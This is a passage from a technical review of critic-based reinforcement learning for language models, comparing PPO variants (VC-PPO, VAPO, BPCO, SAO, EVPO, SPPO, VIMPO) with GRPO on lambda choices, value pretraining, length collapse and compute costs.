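A lack of computation explains some of these results well. A critic given a Sudoku solution doesn't have to search for one, and written reasoning gives it more steps of computation. But in Liang and colleagues' experiments, the correct answer alone didn't bring most of the benefit, which suggests that solving the problem wasn't the main difficulty.

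Standard critics also probably had not reached the limit of what one forward pass can express, since single-pass critics improved with a different loss, with fewer training positions and, slightly, with Wang and colleagues' running total of log-odds. Qi and colleagues also restrict the critic's output to the range of possible rewards and give it privileged information, without making it reason in text. The loss seems to matter less than the input, though no experiment compared the two directly.

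The data are a more likely bottleneck. A standard critic has to learn how well the policy does on each kind of problem from one noisy reward per response, while the policy keeps changing. A critic that also receives labelled responses to the same problem has recent evidence in its input that it would otherwise have to store in its weights. This would explain why a small critic with that evidence can beat a large one without it, and why Shan and colleagues' standard critics varied so much between seeds.

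None of these experiments shows whether the critic's error comes from noisy training targets or from limited computation. Researchers could test this by freezing the policy and training standard critics of several sizes on the average reward of many continuations from each prefix. If the error then fell sharply and larger critics did better, the noise in single rewards was the problem. If the error stayed well above that of a critic that reasons in text and trains on the same averages, the standard critic's single forward pass would be the more likely cause.

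## Training runs on long responses, their failures and repairs

A critic's errors affect only its own predictions when the policy is frozen, but in a full training run they also change the policy, and therefore the responses the critic learns from. Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance Seed described a severe failure of this kind in March 2025. When they used PPO to train a model on competition mathematics, its responses became much shorter even though the reward did not depend on length.

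### How the critic made responses shorter

Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on a few dozen examples to write out its reasoning before answering, then trained it on past AIME problems and some artificial problems of similar difficulty. A program checked only the final answer, giving a reward of 1 if it was correct and −1 if it was wrong. Yet soon after this training began, the responses shrank and accuracy on AIME fell. *VAPO*, a follow-up from the same lab, reports that its PPO baseline ended up answering without any reasoning.

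The critic began as a copy of a reward model that had learned to score only finished responses. Because earlier prefixes look like incomplete answers, the critic gave them lower values than later ones, even when the policy's chance of success had not changed.

In GAE, a rise in the critic's prediction after a token increases that token's advantage. Because the predictions tended to rise, most of the temporal-difference errors were positive, and their sum gave early tokens large positive advantages. At λ = 0.95 the sum effectively covers only about 20 tokens, so the predictions must have risen fastest near the start for the first tokens to get larger advantages than those in the middle of a long response.

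Positive advantages for early tokens do not shorten responses by themselves. The length changes if ending the response gets a larger advantage than continuing it. Suppose the policy is halfway through a solution and would succeed half the time if it kept reasoning, so the true value is 0. The critic predicts −0.6, and its prediction rises by 0.001 with each further token. If the policy keeps reasoning, the advantage at λ = 0.95 is about 20 × 0.001 = 0.02. If it answers immediately, it is right only a quarter of the time, so the average reward is −0.5. But this is still better than the critic's prediction:

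−0.5 − (−0.6) = +0.1

Answering immediately therefore gets the larger advantage, although it halves the chance of success. Each update makes early answers more likely, so the responses get shorter. With an exact critic, continuing would have an advantage of 0 and answering immediately would have an advantage of −0.5.

In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) explain changes in length differently. They argue that PPO with λ below 1 favours short responses when the answer is right and long ones when it is wrong, because a long response spreads a negative reward over more tokens, which lowers the average loss. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four problems it never solved, with a constant reward of −0.5, its responses grew longer as the loss fell.

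The size of the loss is weak evidence for this mechanism, because PPO holds the advantages fixed when it computes the gradient. Errors in the critic could also explain the result. If every response earns −0.5 and the critic predicts a higher value for unfinished text, training favors continuing over ending, and the responses grow longer.

The theory also fits Yuan and colleagues' runs poorly. The problems they used were hard, so most answers were probably wrong, and the theory would then predict longer responses. Instead, the responses got shorter, and the collapse stopped when the researchers trained the critic before the policy. This makes the critic's starting point the more likely cause.

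Even a trained critic's predictions can be biased by response length. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) freezes a critic from a PPO run on mathematics and uses its predictions as the only reward for further training. The policy could exploit the length bias by writing longer or shorter responses, so the paper corrects the predictions for length and converts them to a right-or-wrong score.

### Two repairs and a confusing ablation

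Yuan and colleagues call their repaired method value-calibrated PPO, or VC-PPO. Its first change is *value pretraining*, in which they freeze the policy, sample responses from it, and train the critic on the observed rewards until its loss levels off. Policy training then starts with this critic. The critic's loss fell quickly at first and then more slowly, which they interpret as the critic learning first the range of the rewards and then which tokens help.

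After 100 steps of policy training, accuracy on AIME was 20.6% with a critic pretrained for 50 steps, 30.1% with one pretrained for 100 and 25.1% with one pretrained for 150. The critic may have started to overfit after 100 steps of pretraining.

The second change sets λ = 1 for the critic's targets and a lower λ for the policy's advantages. The table combines two sets of experiments in which the model could use up to about 8,000 tokens. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and Codeforces is a programming competition site.

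| Run | AIME, average | AIME, solved at least once in 32 attempts | GPQA | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6 | 36.7 | 38.7 | 7.3 |
| VC-PPO "without Decoupled-GAE" | 29.4 | 66.7 | 46.9 | 9.9 |
| Full VC-PPO | 41.9 | 76.6 | 48.6 | 11.4 |
| Policy λ = 0.9 | 34.3 | 70.0 | 48.1 | 11.7 |
| Policy λ = 0.95 | 41.3 | 73.3 | 48.7 | 12.8 |
| Policy λ = 0.99 | 41.9 | 76.7 | 48.3 | 11.4 |
| Policy λ = 1.0 | 29.4 | 66.7 | 46.9 | 8.4 |

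The improvement from 5.6% to 41.9% is far too large to be evaluation noise. The contribution of the separate λs is less clear. The row "without Decoupled-GAE" matches the row for a policy λ of 1.0 on three of the four measures, so the two rows probably describe the same run, or the same settings, with λ = 1 for both the critic and the policy.

If so, the 12.5-point gap shows the effect of lowering only the policy's λ while the critic's targets stay the same. The ablation then doesn't test the problem that separate λs were meant to solve. Testing that would require a pretrained critic that keeps training on targets with λ = 0.95. The row for the full method nearly matches the results for λ = 0.99, although the paper gives 0.95 as its default.

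The table also has no row for VC-PPO without value pretraining, although the text says that removing either component lowered performance. *VAPO*, which appeared a month later, provides both missing comparisons. It trains the same base model without the initial fine-tuning and makes seven changes to PPO. Its table shows the AIME 2024 score after removing each change.

| Change removed | What the change does | AIME 2024 |
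|---|---|---|
| None | | 60 |
| Value pretraining | Trains the critic for 50 steps before the policy | 11 |
| Separate λs | Trains the critic on λ = 1 targets | 33 |
| Length-adaptive λ | Raises the policy's λ for longer responses | 45 |
| Higher upper clipping limit | Lets a token's probability rise by 28% before clipping, not 20% | 46 |
| Token-level loss | Gives every token in a batch the same weight | 53 |
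| Imitation of correct responses | Adds a loss that makes them more likely | 54 |
| Group sampling | Samples 16 responses to each of 512 prompts, not one to each of 8,192 | 55 |
| All seven (PPO) | | 5 |

Without value pretraining, the responses collapsed in the same way as under PPO, even with the other six changes in place. When the critic and policy shared one λ, the score fell by 27 points. *VAPO* attributes this drop to rewards that fade as they pass back through the response. This effect of bootstrapped critic targets does not seem to have shown up in the earlier ablation.

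The drops add up to 123 points, although the seven changes together raised the score by only 55. Many of the changes therefore depend on one another, and no drop measures how much its change alone would add to ordinary PPO. Three runs of the full method peaked at 60 to 61, but the paper reports only one score for each ablation.

### What the critic should learn before training

Pretraining the critic on the initial policy's responses can cause a different problem with length. In *S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), only 5.0% of a 35-billion-parameter model's responses longer than 24,000 tokens were correct before reinforcement learning, but 61.8% were correct after 1,600 gradient steps. A critic pretrained only on the early responses would learn that very long reasoning almost always fails, which stops being true as the policy improves. If the policy's λ is below 1, this critic could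 discourage long reasoning just as the policy gets better at it.

They therefore pretrained the critic on responses from several policies of different strengths. Early in training, this critic's predictions were more accurate than those of a critic pretrained only on the initial policy's responses, though the gap later shrank. The policy trained with it also reached a higher final score. The two critics trained on different amounts of data, so the variety of policies may not fully explain these results.

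A new critic's output layer can also dominate its first updates. In Shen and colleagues' model, this layer had only 2,048 parameters but accounted for over 99% of the gradient's squared size during the first ten updates. Training software usually *clips* gradients, shrinking the whole gradient when its size exceeds a threshold. With the common threshold of 1, clipping occurred in 99.7% of updates and shrank the gradients for the rest of the network along with those for the output layer.

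Raising the clipping threshold to 10 reduced that share to 12.5%, but the final loss was 0.20 with either threshold and without clipping, possibly because the Adam family of optimisers, standard for language models, already adjusts each parameter's update for the recent size of its gradient. If clipping shrinks every gradient by a similar factor, the updates hardly change. Smaller initial weights in the output layer had a clearer effect, cutting the early loss from 0.72 to 0.45 and the final loss from 0.24 to 0.21.

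*T1* (2026), which trains agents to work in a command-line terminal, shows how poorly a critic can predict rewards without preliminary training. The critic's explained variance was negative in 30 of 58 logged steps. It started at −33.6, which means the prediction errors varied about 35 times as much as the rewards themselves, making the critic a far noisier baseline than a constant. After one pass of preliminary training on a set of terminal tasks, the explained variance never fell below zero and settled between 0.71 and 0.86. In test runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, raising the critic's learning rate from 10 to 20 times the policy's lifted explained variance from −39 to 0.11.

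Value pretraining may matter less when λ = 1, because a poor critic then adds noise but no bias. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) started the critic from the base language model with a random output layer and used λ = 1 throughout. It describes no value pretraining, and training was stable for models of up to 32 billion parameters. The critic had also never been a reward model, so it had not learned to give unfinished text a low score.

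The ByteDance repairs were not always enough. When Hou and colleagues tried *VAPO* in a system that runs generation and training at the same time, training quickly collapsed. Their own method was stable for about 1,000 steps. They updated the critic more often than the policy, used more pretraining data, and froze the critic's attention layers, which had produced most of its unusually large gradients.

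### A dataset that training should be able to fit

A large training run may give a poor result because the problems are hard, the model is weak or the algorithm is faulty. To test the algorithm alone, in August 2026 Qi and colleagues took 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve and trained the model on them for 1,500 iterations of 1,024 responses, or about 1,050 attempts per problem. A model trained with a sound method should solve nearly all of these problems, so failure suggests that the method is at fault. They also tracked accuracy on AIME 2025, since a model can fit such a small dataset without improving at anything else.

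In this test, with λ = 1 for both the critic and the policy, PPO's training reward rose at first and then collapsed. Bootstrapping couldn't have caused this, because at λ = 1 the critic's predictions serve only as a baseline. Qi and colleagues changed how PPO limits its updates. PPO clips relative changes in a token's probability, which restricts unlikely tokens most in absolute terms. Their replacement, DPPO (divergence proximal policy optimization), sets the same absolute limit for every token. With this change and the same kind of critic, training was stable.

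*Unlocking the Critic* also attributes the instability of critics on long responses to the update procedure. It reports that critics become more stable when each policy update is small and has low variance.

Lowering λ to 0.99 made DPPO unstable again, because the critic's errors now entered the advantages directly. Qi and colleagues kept this setting to stress-test their next changes.

They first limited the critic's output to the range of possible rewards, because with λ below 1 the impossible values that a standard linear layer can predict become part of the advantages. For an output z, the new prediction is

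v = R_min + (R_max − R_min) × (1/2 + arctan(z)/π)

The bounded prediction is always strictly between the lowest reward, R_min, and the highest, R_max. An output of 0 gives a prediction halfway between them. With bounded predictions, the training reward approached 1 even at λ = 0.99.

Next, they trained the critic on the observed rewards instead of bootstrapped targets with λ = 0.99. Explained variance was lower than the misleadingly high figures for the bootstrapped targets, but the policy learned faster and more steadily.

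They then removed *advantage normalisation*. Many PPO implementations subtract the mean advantage of each batch and divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages always have the same spread. This is a problem when the policy is nearly perfect. Suppose 99% of responses succeed and the critic correctly predicts 0.99 everywhere. Each success has an advantage of +0.01 and each failure −0.99. The standard deviation is about 0.1, so normalisation makes these about +0.1 and −10. At a success rate of 50%, they would be only +1 and −1. Normalisation therefore keeps the updates large when there is almost nothing left to learn, and it magnifies noise as well as signal.

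Qi and colleagues also object that subtracting the mean can turn small positive advantages negative. The sign change is probably less harmful, because the mean acts much like a constant baseline and barely changes the expected gradient. Without normalisation, the training reward was about the same and accuracy on AIME 2025 was higher.

Giving the critic the correct answer sped up learning on the training problems, but AIME accuracy peaked earlier and then declined. Better predictions from the critic do not always produce a better policy. In their own mathematics runs, Wei and colleagues compared a critic given the reference answer and solution with one given neither. At the last token, the first explained 97% of the variation in rewards and the second 53%, but the resulting policies differed by at most 0.9 points on held-out problems.

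The last change was to the policy's λ. With λ = 0.99, the model fit the training problems fastest, but its AIME accuracy dropped after an early peak. Its accuracy did not drop this way with λ = 1, but it learned more slowly. With a length-adaptive λ (α = 0.4), it learned faster than with λ = 1 and lost less AIME accuracy than with λ = 0.99. Qi and colleagues call the combined method Best Practice Critic Optimization (BPCO).

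### BPCO on larger problems

The larger experiments compared BPCO with a group baseline that used 16 responses per prompt, and with an older critic. The older critic already had separate λs and a length-adaptive λ, but kept the unbounded output and advantage normalisation. All three methods used DPPO and the same number of responses per iteration, so the comparison with the older critic measures only the effect of bounding the output and removing advantage normalisation.

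BPCO beat both alternatives with the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 40,300 mathematics problems, with responses of up to 24,000 tokens. Its critic also explained more of the variation in rewards than the older critic. Removing the bound on predictions slowed learning and lowered AIME accuracy. Restoring normalisation did only modest harm, perhaps because the policy was still far from perfect. Giving the critic the correct answer helped, unlike in the small test. Overfitting was less of a concern with nearly 28 times as many problems.

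The results were more mixed on two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model that uses about 3 billion parameters for each token. BPCO beat the group baseline when training started from the post-trained version and roughly matched it on the base version. With the older critic, the post-trained version's AIME accuracy stopped improving after 100 steps.

In a fourth test, another language model scored open-ended responses against written criteria. BPCO learned faster than the group baseline, which eventually caught up. Showing the criteria to the critic improved its predictions but not the policy.

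The comparison gives each method the same number of responses but, as Qi and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't count the computation and memory that the critic needs.

### The dispute over the policy's λ

Most of these studies train the critic on observed rewards, but they use different values of λ for the policy. The table converts each value to 1/(1 − λ), which is roughly the number of later tokens that GAE takes into account. It assumes a response of 8,000 tokens, although actual lengths differed between the studies.

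| Study | Policy λ | Tokens ahead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 0.95 | 20 | 41.3% on AIME |
| | 0.99 | 100 | 41.9% |
| | 1 | All | 29.4% |
| *VAPO* | Adaptive, α = 0.05 | 400 | 60, compared with 45 without the adaptive λ |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.95 | 20 | Slow, with unstable response lengths |
| | 1 | All | Fast and stable |
| Qi and colleagues | 0.99 | 100 | Fastest, but AIME accuracy fell after its peak |
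| | Adaptive, α = 0.4 | 3,200 | Best compromise |
| | 1 | All | Slower, without the decline |

Yuan and colleagues tested no λ between 0.99, which gives a horizon of about 100 tokens, and 1, which covers the whole response. *VAPO* and Qi and colleagues found their best settings in that range. So λ = 1 did badly in Yuan and colleagues' setup, but the best λ may be higher than 0.99. Venkatraman and colleagues also found that a λ just below 1 beat λ = 1. The sharpest conflict is between Yuan and colleagues and Hu and colleagues, who got opposite results when comparing λ = 0.95 with λ = 1.

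Batch size could explain part of this conflict, because a larger batch reduces the noise at λ = 1 but not the bias at a lower λ. Wei and colleagues tested this with a 3-billion-parameter model and three training runs per setting. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. With a larger α, the advantages depend less on the critic's later predictions.

| Responses per policy update | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1.5 |
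|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| 16 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| 64 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| 256 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| 1,024 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| 4,096 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |

With small batches, all three settings did about equally well, given the variation between runs. From 256 responses upwards, α = 0.1 fell behind by one to two points. Hu and colleagues used 8,192 responses for each policy update, so their preference for λ = 1 fits this pattern. But this difference is much smaller than the 12.5-point gap Yuan and colleagues found, and the mathematics runs did not include λ = 1 itself. In simulated control tasks, λ = 1 scored almost exactly the same as α = 1.5.

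PPO's clipping is another possible explanation. Hu and colleagues made only one policy update per batch, so the probability ratios were still about 1 and clipping had essentially no effect. Yuan and colleagues split each batch into several smaller updates, where clipping does matter. In Qi and colleagues' test, λ = 1 failed with PPO's clipping and worked with DPPO's. Noisy advantages at λ = 1 may therefore do the most damage when combined with repeated clipped updates. This combination doesn't always fail, since *T1* uses λ = 1 with ordinary clipping. No study has varied λ and the clipping rule together on the same long-response task.

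The critics also differed. Yuan and colleagues pretrained theirs and kept its targets at λ = 1 while they changed the policy's λ. Common implementations use one λ for both. If Hu and colleagues also used one λ for both in this comparison, their run at 0.95 trained a new critic on bootstrapped targets, and its failure is weak evidence about how a lower policy λ would work with a well-trained critic.

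The length of training may also matter. Yuan and colleagues recommend a lower λ partly because it converges faster when computation is limited. If λ = 1 is mainly slower, as in Qi and colleagues' test, stopping early would exaggerate its disadvantage. In a longer run, λ = 1 could do better than the lower λ if the lower λ started to overfit.

Fatemi and colleagues argue for avoiding λ = 1 because the effect of critic errors could grow in proportion to the length of the response. Their bound adds up the largest possible change in the prediction at every token. At λ = 1, however, the intermediate changes cancel and leave R − v(s_t). If rewards and predictions are between 0 and 1, this difference stays between −1 and 1, however long the response is. They also report slower and less stable training at λ = 1, but their theorem does not explain it well.

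For agents, the best λ also depends on what counts as one step. *Turn-PPO* (2025) estimates one advantage per turn of an online shopping task, rather than one per token, and found that λ = 0.9 worked best with a discount factor of 0.99. At λ = 0.9, the estimate extends about ten steps ahead, which may cover most of a shopping session if each step is a turn, but only a small part of a sentence if each step is a token.

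### How much one run can show

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so with 32 attempts at each, an accuracy near 40% has a standard error of at most 1.6 points from sampling the answers. Yuan and colleagues' results for 0.95 and 0.99 are indistinguishable at this precision, while the gap between 0.99 and 1 is well above the standard error. More attempts would not show how much the results vary between training runs. Neither Yuan and colleagues nor Qi and colleagues report repeated runs for their comparisons, and Shen and colleagues say they did not assess this variation systematically.

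Repeating runs is especially important when some of them collapse. Suppose two equally good settings each collapse in half of their runs. If researchers try each once, there is a 25% chance that the first collapses and the second succeeds, which would look like strong evidence that the second is better.

Several labs found that value pretraining improved the critic or the policy, so the evidence for it is stronger than the evidence for any particular λ. Evidence of the collapse in response length comes mainly from *VC-PPO* and *VAPO*, which share a lab, several authors and a base model. Because both papers report the collapse, a coding error or an unlucky run is a less likely explanation, but they don't show how often it would happen with another model or a critic that did not start as a reward model.

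## Comparisons of training with and without a critic

Many developers avoided these problems by training without a critic. *DeepSeekMath* justified GRPO on the grounds that it uses fewer training resources. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the same company, adds that a critic is typically as large as the policy.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also compares the results of PPO, which trains a critic, and GRPO, which does not. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with λ = 0.95, the default in most open-source PPO code, but nearly matched it with λ = 1. DeepSeek preferred GRPO because PPO needs careful tuning of λ and because a critic takes extra memory and computation, which matters most for large models on limited hardware.

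Most groups that tried to reproduce DeepSeek-R1 also used its algorithm, GRPO. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of these projects, lists Skywork-OR1, Light-R1, DeepScaleR and Mini-R1 as GRPO runs and VC-PPO as an exception. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains a model to solve mathematics problems with tools, gives the same reason as DeepSeek for using GRPO, which is that it needs less computation because it has no value function. Liu and colleagues add that critics are inaccurate when the only reward comes at the end of a long response. They count GSPO, used for Alibaba's Qwen models, and DAPO among GRPO's successful variants.

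The saving is smaller than it looks, because developers often run GRPO with far more responses per prompt than PPO, as Lambert points out.

### Open-Reasoner-Zero and the repetition argument

Hu and colleagues chose PPO for Open-Reasoner-Zero because they found that its critic identified bad patterns such as endless repetition. In one response, the model works out that the answer is 1352/51 and then writes the same fraction over and over, and the critic's predictions were lower in the repetitive part. They also found that, in most training iterations, PPO gave the tokens after the start of a repetition more negative advantages than GRPO would have.

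However, the low predictions can't explain this result. With λ = 1, the advantage is R − v(s_t), so a lower prediction makes it higher. Suppose a repetitive response fails (R = 0) on a prompt with a success rate of 50%. Subtracting the group mean gives every token an advantage of −0.5. If a critic's prediction has fallen to 0.1 because of the repetition, the next tokens get only −0.1. An exact critic would also give these tokens a small penalty, since they hardly affect the outcome by then.

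The more negative advantages probably have another cause. If all responses to a prompt fail, GRPO gives every token an advantage of zero, while PPO still gives a token a negative advantage whenever the critic predicts a reward above zero. The two methods also scale their advantages differently.

Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B did about as well as models trained without a critic. It scored 48.1% on AIME 2024, 92.2% on MATH500 and 55.5% on GPQA Diamond, while DeepSeek's GRPO model from the same base scored 47.0%, 91.6% and 55.0%. Hu and colleagues emphasise that they needed only a tenth of the training steps, but a step can contain any number of responses, and theirs had 8,192 per policy update. The training data also differed. Hu and colleagues also tested DAPO's 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 48.3% on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, it scored 37.9% and Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 36.0%.

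### Restoring the critic for agents

Hou and colleagues used a critic for a different reason. Their method, Single-rollout Asynchronous Optimization (SAO), trains agents on tasks that can take up to 300 turns. It runs generation and training at the same time and trains on each response as soon as it is finished. A group baseline would require waiting for the other responses to the same prompt. Some settings, such as learning from live users, also provide only one response per prompt.

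In the main comparison, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved mathematics problems with Python. Each batch had 128 responses, from 16 prompts with GRPO and 128 prompts with SAO. SAO also changes the clipping rule by dropping a token from the update if the token's probability has changed too much in either direction since it was generated. PPO's clipping ignores some of these changes. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

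| Method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | HMMT Nov 2025 | IMOAnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 80.4 | 53.3 | 75.2 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 84.2 | 54.8 | 76.0 | 55.8 |
| GRPO with SAO's clipping rule | 93.5 | 70.8 | 84.0 | 70.0 |
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 | 88.3 | 74.0 |

Ordinary GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, so its row in the table shows the scores from just before the collapse. The new clipping rule accounts for most of the improvement. SAO still leads GRPO with the new rule by about four points on every benchmark in the table, which on AIME means roughly one more problem out of 30. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, the scores were 23.0% before training, 27.0% with GRPO and the new clipping rule, and 29.8% with SAO.

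The critic may not account for all of this four-point advantage, because SAO also used eight times as many different prompts per batch. Hou and colleagues tested another method with one response per prompt, which averaged the prompt's eight most recent rewards to get the baseline. It reached only 79.8% on AIME 2025 and 55.3% on BeyondAIME, so more varied prompts alone were not enough. But this method was a weak alternative, because those rewards came from older versions of the policy.

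Another experiment simulated learning from users whose preferences change. A model acting as the user rewarded one writing style, then switched to a different one. SAO recovered faster than a version that used the average of the last 128 rewards as its baseline, because that average still included rewards based on the old preference.

SAO was part of the training of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active for each token. This shows that a critic is practical at that scale, but the paper does not compare SAO with GRPO on a model of that size.

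### When a critic adds noise

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, ask when a critic is worse than a constant baseline. Their argument uses three variances. S is the variance of the true values across prefixes, E is the variance of the critic's errors, and N is the variance in reward that remains once the prefix is known. With λ = 1 and errors independent of that remaining noise, the variance of the advantages is

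S + N with the average reward as the baseline

E + N with the critic as the baseline

The critic therefore helps only if E is smaller than S. Neither can be observed directly, but explained variance shows which is larger:

1 − (E + N)/(S + N) = (S − E)/(S + N)

This is positive when the critic reduces the variance and negative when it increases it.

Suppose half the responses to a prompt are at prefixes with a value of 0.6 and half are at prefixes with a value of 0.4. The variance between prefixes is then S = 0.01, and the average variance of the reward within a prefix is N = 0.24. A perfect critic lowers the variance only from 0.25 to 0.24, while one with a typical error of 0.2 raises it to 0.28. When the only reward comes at the end, most of the variation is noise that no critic can predict, so a bad critic can raise the variance by more than a perfect critic would lower it.

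Pan and colleagues' experiments fit this argument. When they trained a model with PPO on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the critic's explained variance stayed low for about 150 steps and the policy learned little. Training went faster when they used the average reward instead of the critic for the first 50 steps, or when they pretrained the critic for 200 steps. On FrozenLake, adding noise to a trained critic's predictions lowered performance, and enough noise made training collapse.

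The EVPO method samples several responses to each prompt and calculates the critic's explained variance on them. If the explained variance is positive, EVPO uses the critic's predictions as the baseline. Otherwise, it uses the group's average reward. The table shows the best success rate each method reached during training. WebShop is a simulated online shop. The mathematics runs used a 7-billion-parameter model, and the other runs used a 3-billion-parameter model.

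| Method | Sokoban | FrozenLake | WebShop | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.9% | 13.3% | 2.5% | 33.2% |
| PPO | 31.4% | 61.1% | 25.2% | 37.3% |
| GRPO | 15.6% | 23.4% | 14.3% | 37.9% |
| EVPO | 60.4% | 68.4% | 30.3% | 41.6% |

PPO clearly beat GRPO on the three multi-turn tasks, but the two were nearly tied on mathematics. A plausible reason is that the true value changes more during the multi-turn tasks. In Sokoban, for example, pushing a box into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. The scores come from only 32 test problems with 16 attempts each, and all of them are somewhat too high because each is the best score reached during training.

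EVPO used the critic more often as training progressed, except on FrozenLake, where the trend reversed around step 80. Pan and colleagues also tried switching at explained variances of −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, but switching at zero worked best.

The switching rule has two weaknesses. Explained variance ignores errors that are the same for all responses, so on a prompt with a value of 0.5, a critic that always predicts 0.9 gets the same explained variance as one that always predicts 0.5. The group average would avoid this error. The estimate of explained variance is also noisy. In the example above, with 16 responses, even a perfect critic would have a positive explained variance only about two thirds of the time.

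The rule also uses a response's own reward to choose its baseline, which violates the independence condition and can bias the gradient. Pan and colleagues prove that EVPO's variance is never higher than the better baseline's, but the proof assumes that the rule always identifies the better baseline.

A weighted average of the two baselines would be better in theory. Pan and colleagues rejected this because they thought the best weight couldn't be calculated without the true values. But TETHER, by Venkatraman and colleagues, estimates such a weight from the observed rewards.

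### One value for the whole response

If the critic helps mainly by estimating how hard a prompt is, it may not need to predict anything else. *SPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic to predict only the prompt's success rate. Every token in the response then gets the advantage R − v(prompt). The baseline v(prompt) is the same kind as GRPO's, but it requires only one response per prompt.

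They motivate the change with plots in which an ordinary critic's predictions for correct and wrong responses differ only near the end. They object that the advantages in a correct response then shrink towards zero in its last part. This is not necessarily a flaw, because an exact critic also gives tokens zero advantage once the outcome is certain. The critic's failure to distinguish the responses earlier is better evidence that it is bad.

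The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for two models that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's responses.

| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 45.0% | 52.5% |
| PPO | 44.1% | 56.4% |
| RLOO | 46.2% | 57.0% |
| GRPO, 8 responses per prompt | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| SPPO | 48.1% | 58.1% |
| SPPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter critic | – | 58.6% |

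SPPO's lead over GRPO is about one point or less, but SPPO trained much faster. With the larger model, it reached its best results in about 22 hours, and the paper reports a speedup of 5.9 times over GRPO. Some of this speedup may come from smaller batches rather than from the critic. If both methods used 512 prompts per step, GRPO generated 4,096 responses per step and SPPO only 512. GRPO would also have updated more often with 64 prompts per step.

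SPPO's critic was only moderately accurate, with a correlation of 0.64 between its predictions and the actual success rates on 200 prompts with 64 attempts each. The model solved most prompts either nearly always or almost never, but the critic predicted about 0.8 for the easy ones and 0.5 for the hardest ones. SPPO therefore gives every failure on the hardest prompts an advantage of about −0.5, while GRPO gives it zero. The effect of these penalties averages out over possible responses, but they add noise. SPPO still worked, which suggests that a rough estimate of difficulty is enough for a useful baseline.

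### A value derived from the policy

Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VIMPO*, get an advantage for each token without training a critic. They start from the penalty that many recipes use to keep the policy π close to a frozen reference model π_ref. Suppose the policy at each prefix maximises the expected reward minus β times the divergence KL from the reference, which is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's next tokens. The best policy is then

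π(y|s) = π_ref(y|s) e^(V(sy)/β) / Z(s)

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives

β log(π(y|s)/π_ref(y|s)) = V(sy) − β log Z(s)

Averaging both sides over the next token gives β KL(s) = V(s) − β log Z(s). Subtracting this from the line above removes Z:

β log(π(y|s)/π_ref(y|s)) − β KL(s) = V(sy) − V(s) = A(s, y)

The advantage of a token is therefore β times the amount by which its log-ratio exceeds the average.

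For example, suppose the response is a single token, the reward is 1 for *b* and 0 for *a*, the reference model picks each half the time, and β = 1. The best policy picks *b* with probability 0.731. The log-ratio is 0.380 for *b* and −0.620 for *a*, and the divergence is 0.111. The formula gives advantages of 0.269 for *b* and −0.731 for *a*, which equal each token's reward minus the expected reward of 0.731.

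This works only for the best policy. At the start of training, the policy is the same as the reference model, so the formula gives every token an advantage of zero. VIMPO therefore needs a separate loss to bring in the rewards. The advantages along a response should add up to its reward minus the value of the prompt, which VIMPO estimates from the average reward m of eight responses:

Loss = ½ [Σ_t (β log(π/π_ref) − β KL) − (R − m)]²

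A second loss uses the advantages from the formula in a PPO-style update.

In practice, the first loss may act much like an ordinary group baseline. While the sum of the log-ratios minus the divergences is near zero, the loss has gradient −β(R − m) Σ_t ∇log π, so minimising it moves the policy in the same direction as the policy gradient with the group mean subtracted. With the experiments' β of 0.0005, a response with R − m = 0.5 would need a sum of 1,000 to reach the target, in at most 4,096 tokens. The sum probably stays far below that, so the difference from GRPO must come mainly from the second loss, without which the model learned more slowly.

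VIMPO averaged 39.5% on four mathematics benchmarks with Qwen3-4B-Base, and GRPO averaged 37.4%. When a quarter of the rewards were flipped at random, VIMPO scored 35.9% after 200 steps and GRPO scored 32.2%. Each result comes from one run, and Kang and colleagues did not compare VIMPO with PPO.

### What each method costs

Kazemnejad and colleagues estimate that a 7-billion-parameter critic needs 112 GB for its weights, gradients and optimiser data, or 16 bytes per parameter. At that rate, a 1.5-billion-parameter critic needs 24 GB. Using a smaller critic reduces peak memory by a smaller percentage than critic memory, because other data also takes up space. SPPO's small critic reduced peak memory by 12.8%. A frozen reference model needs only its weights, which take about 14 GB for 7 billion parameters at two bytes each.

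| Method | Networks besides the policy | Responses per prompt | Waits for a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | None, or a frozen reference model | Several | Yes |
| PPO | Critic, sometimes a reference model | One or more | No |
| SAO | Critic | One | No |
| SPPO | Critic, which can be small | One | No |
| EVPO | Critic | Several | Yes |
| VIMPO | Frozen reference model | Eight in the experiments | Yes |

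EVPO needs the computing resources of both approaches. VIMPO doesn't use a critic, but it needs the reference model's full next-token distribution at every position. The GRPO runs it was compared with had no penalty for drifting from a reference model, so they didn't need one.

When eight responses are sampled per prompt, all eight go into the gradient. A batch of 128 responses takes about as long to generate from 16 prompts as from 128, so training does not need eight times as much compute. The main disadvantages are that each batch covers fewer problems and the baseline is noisy.

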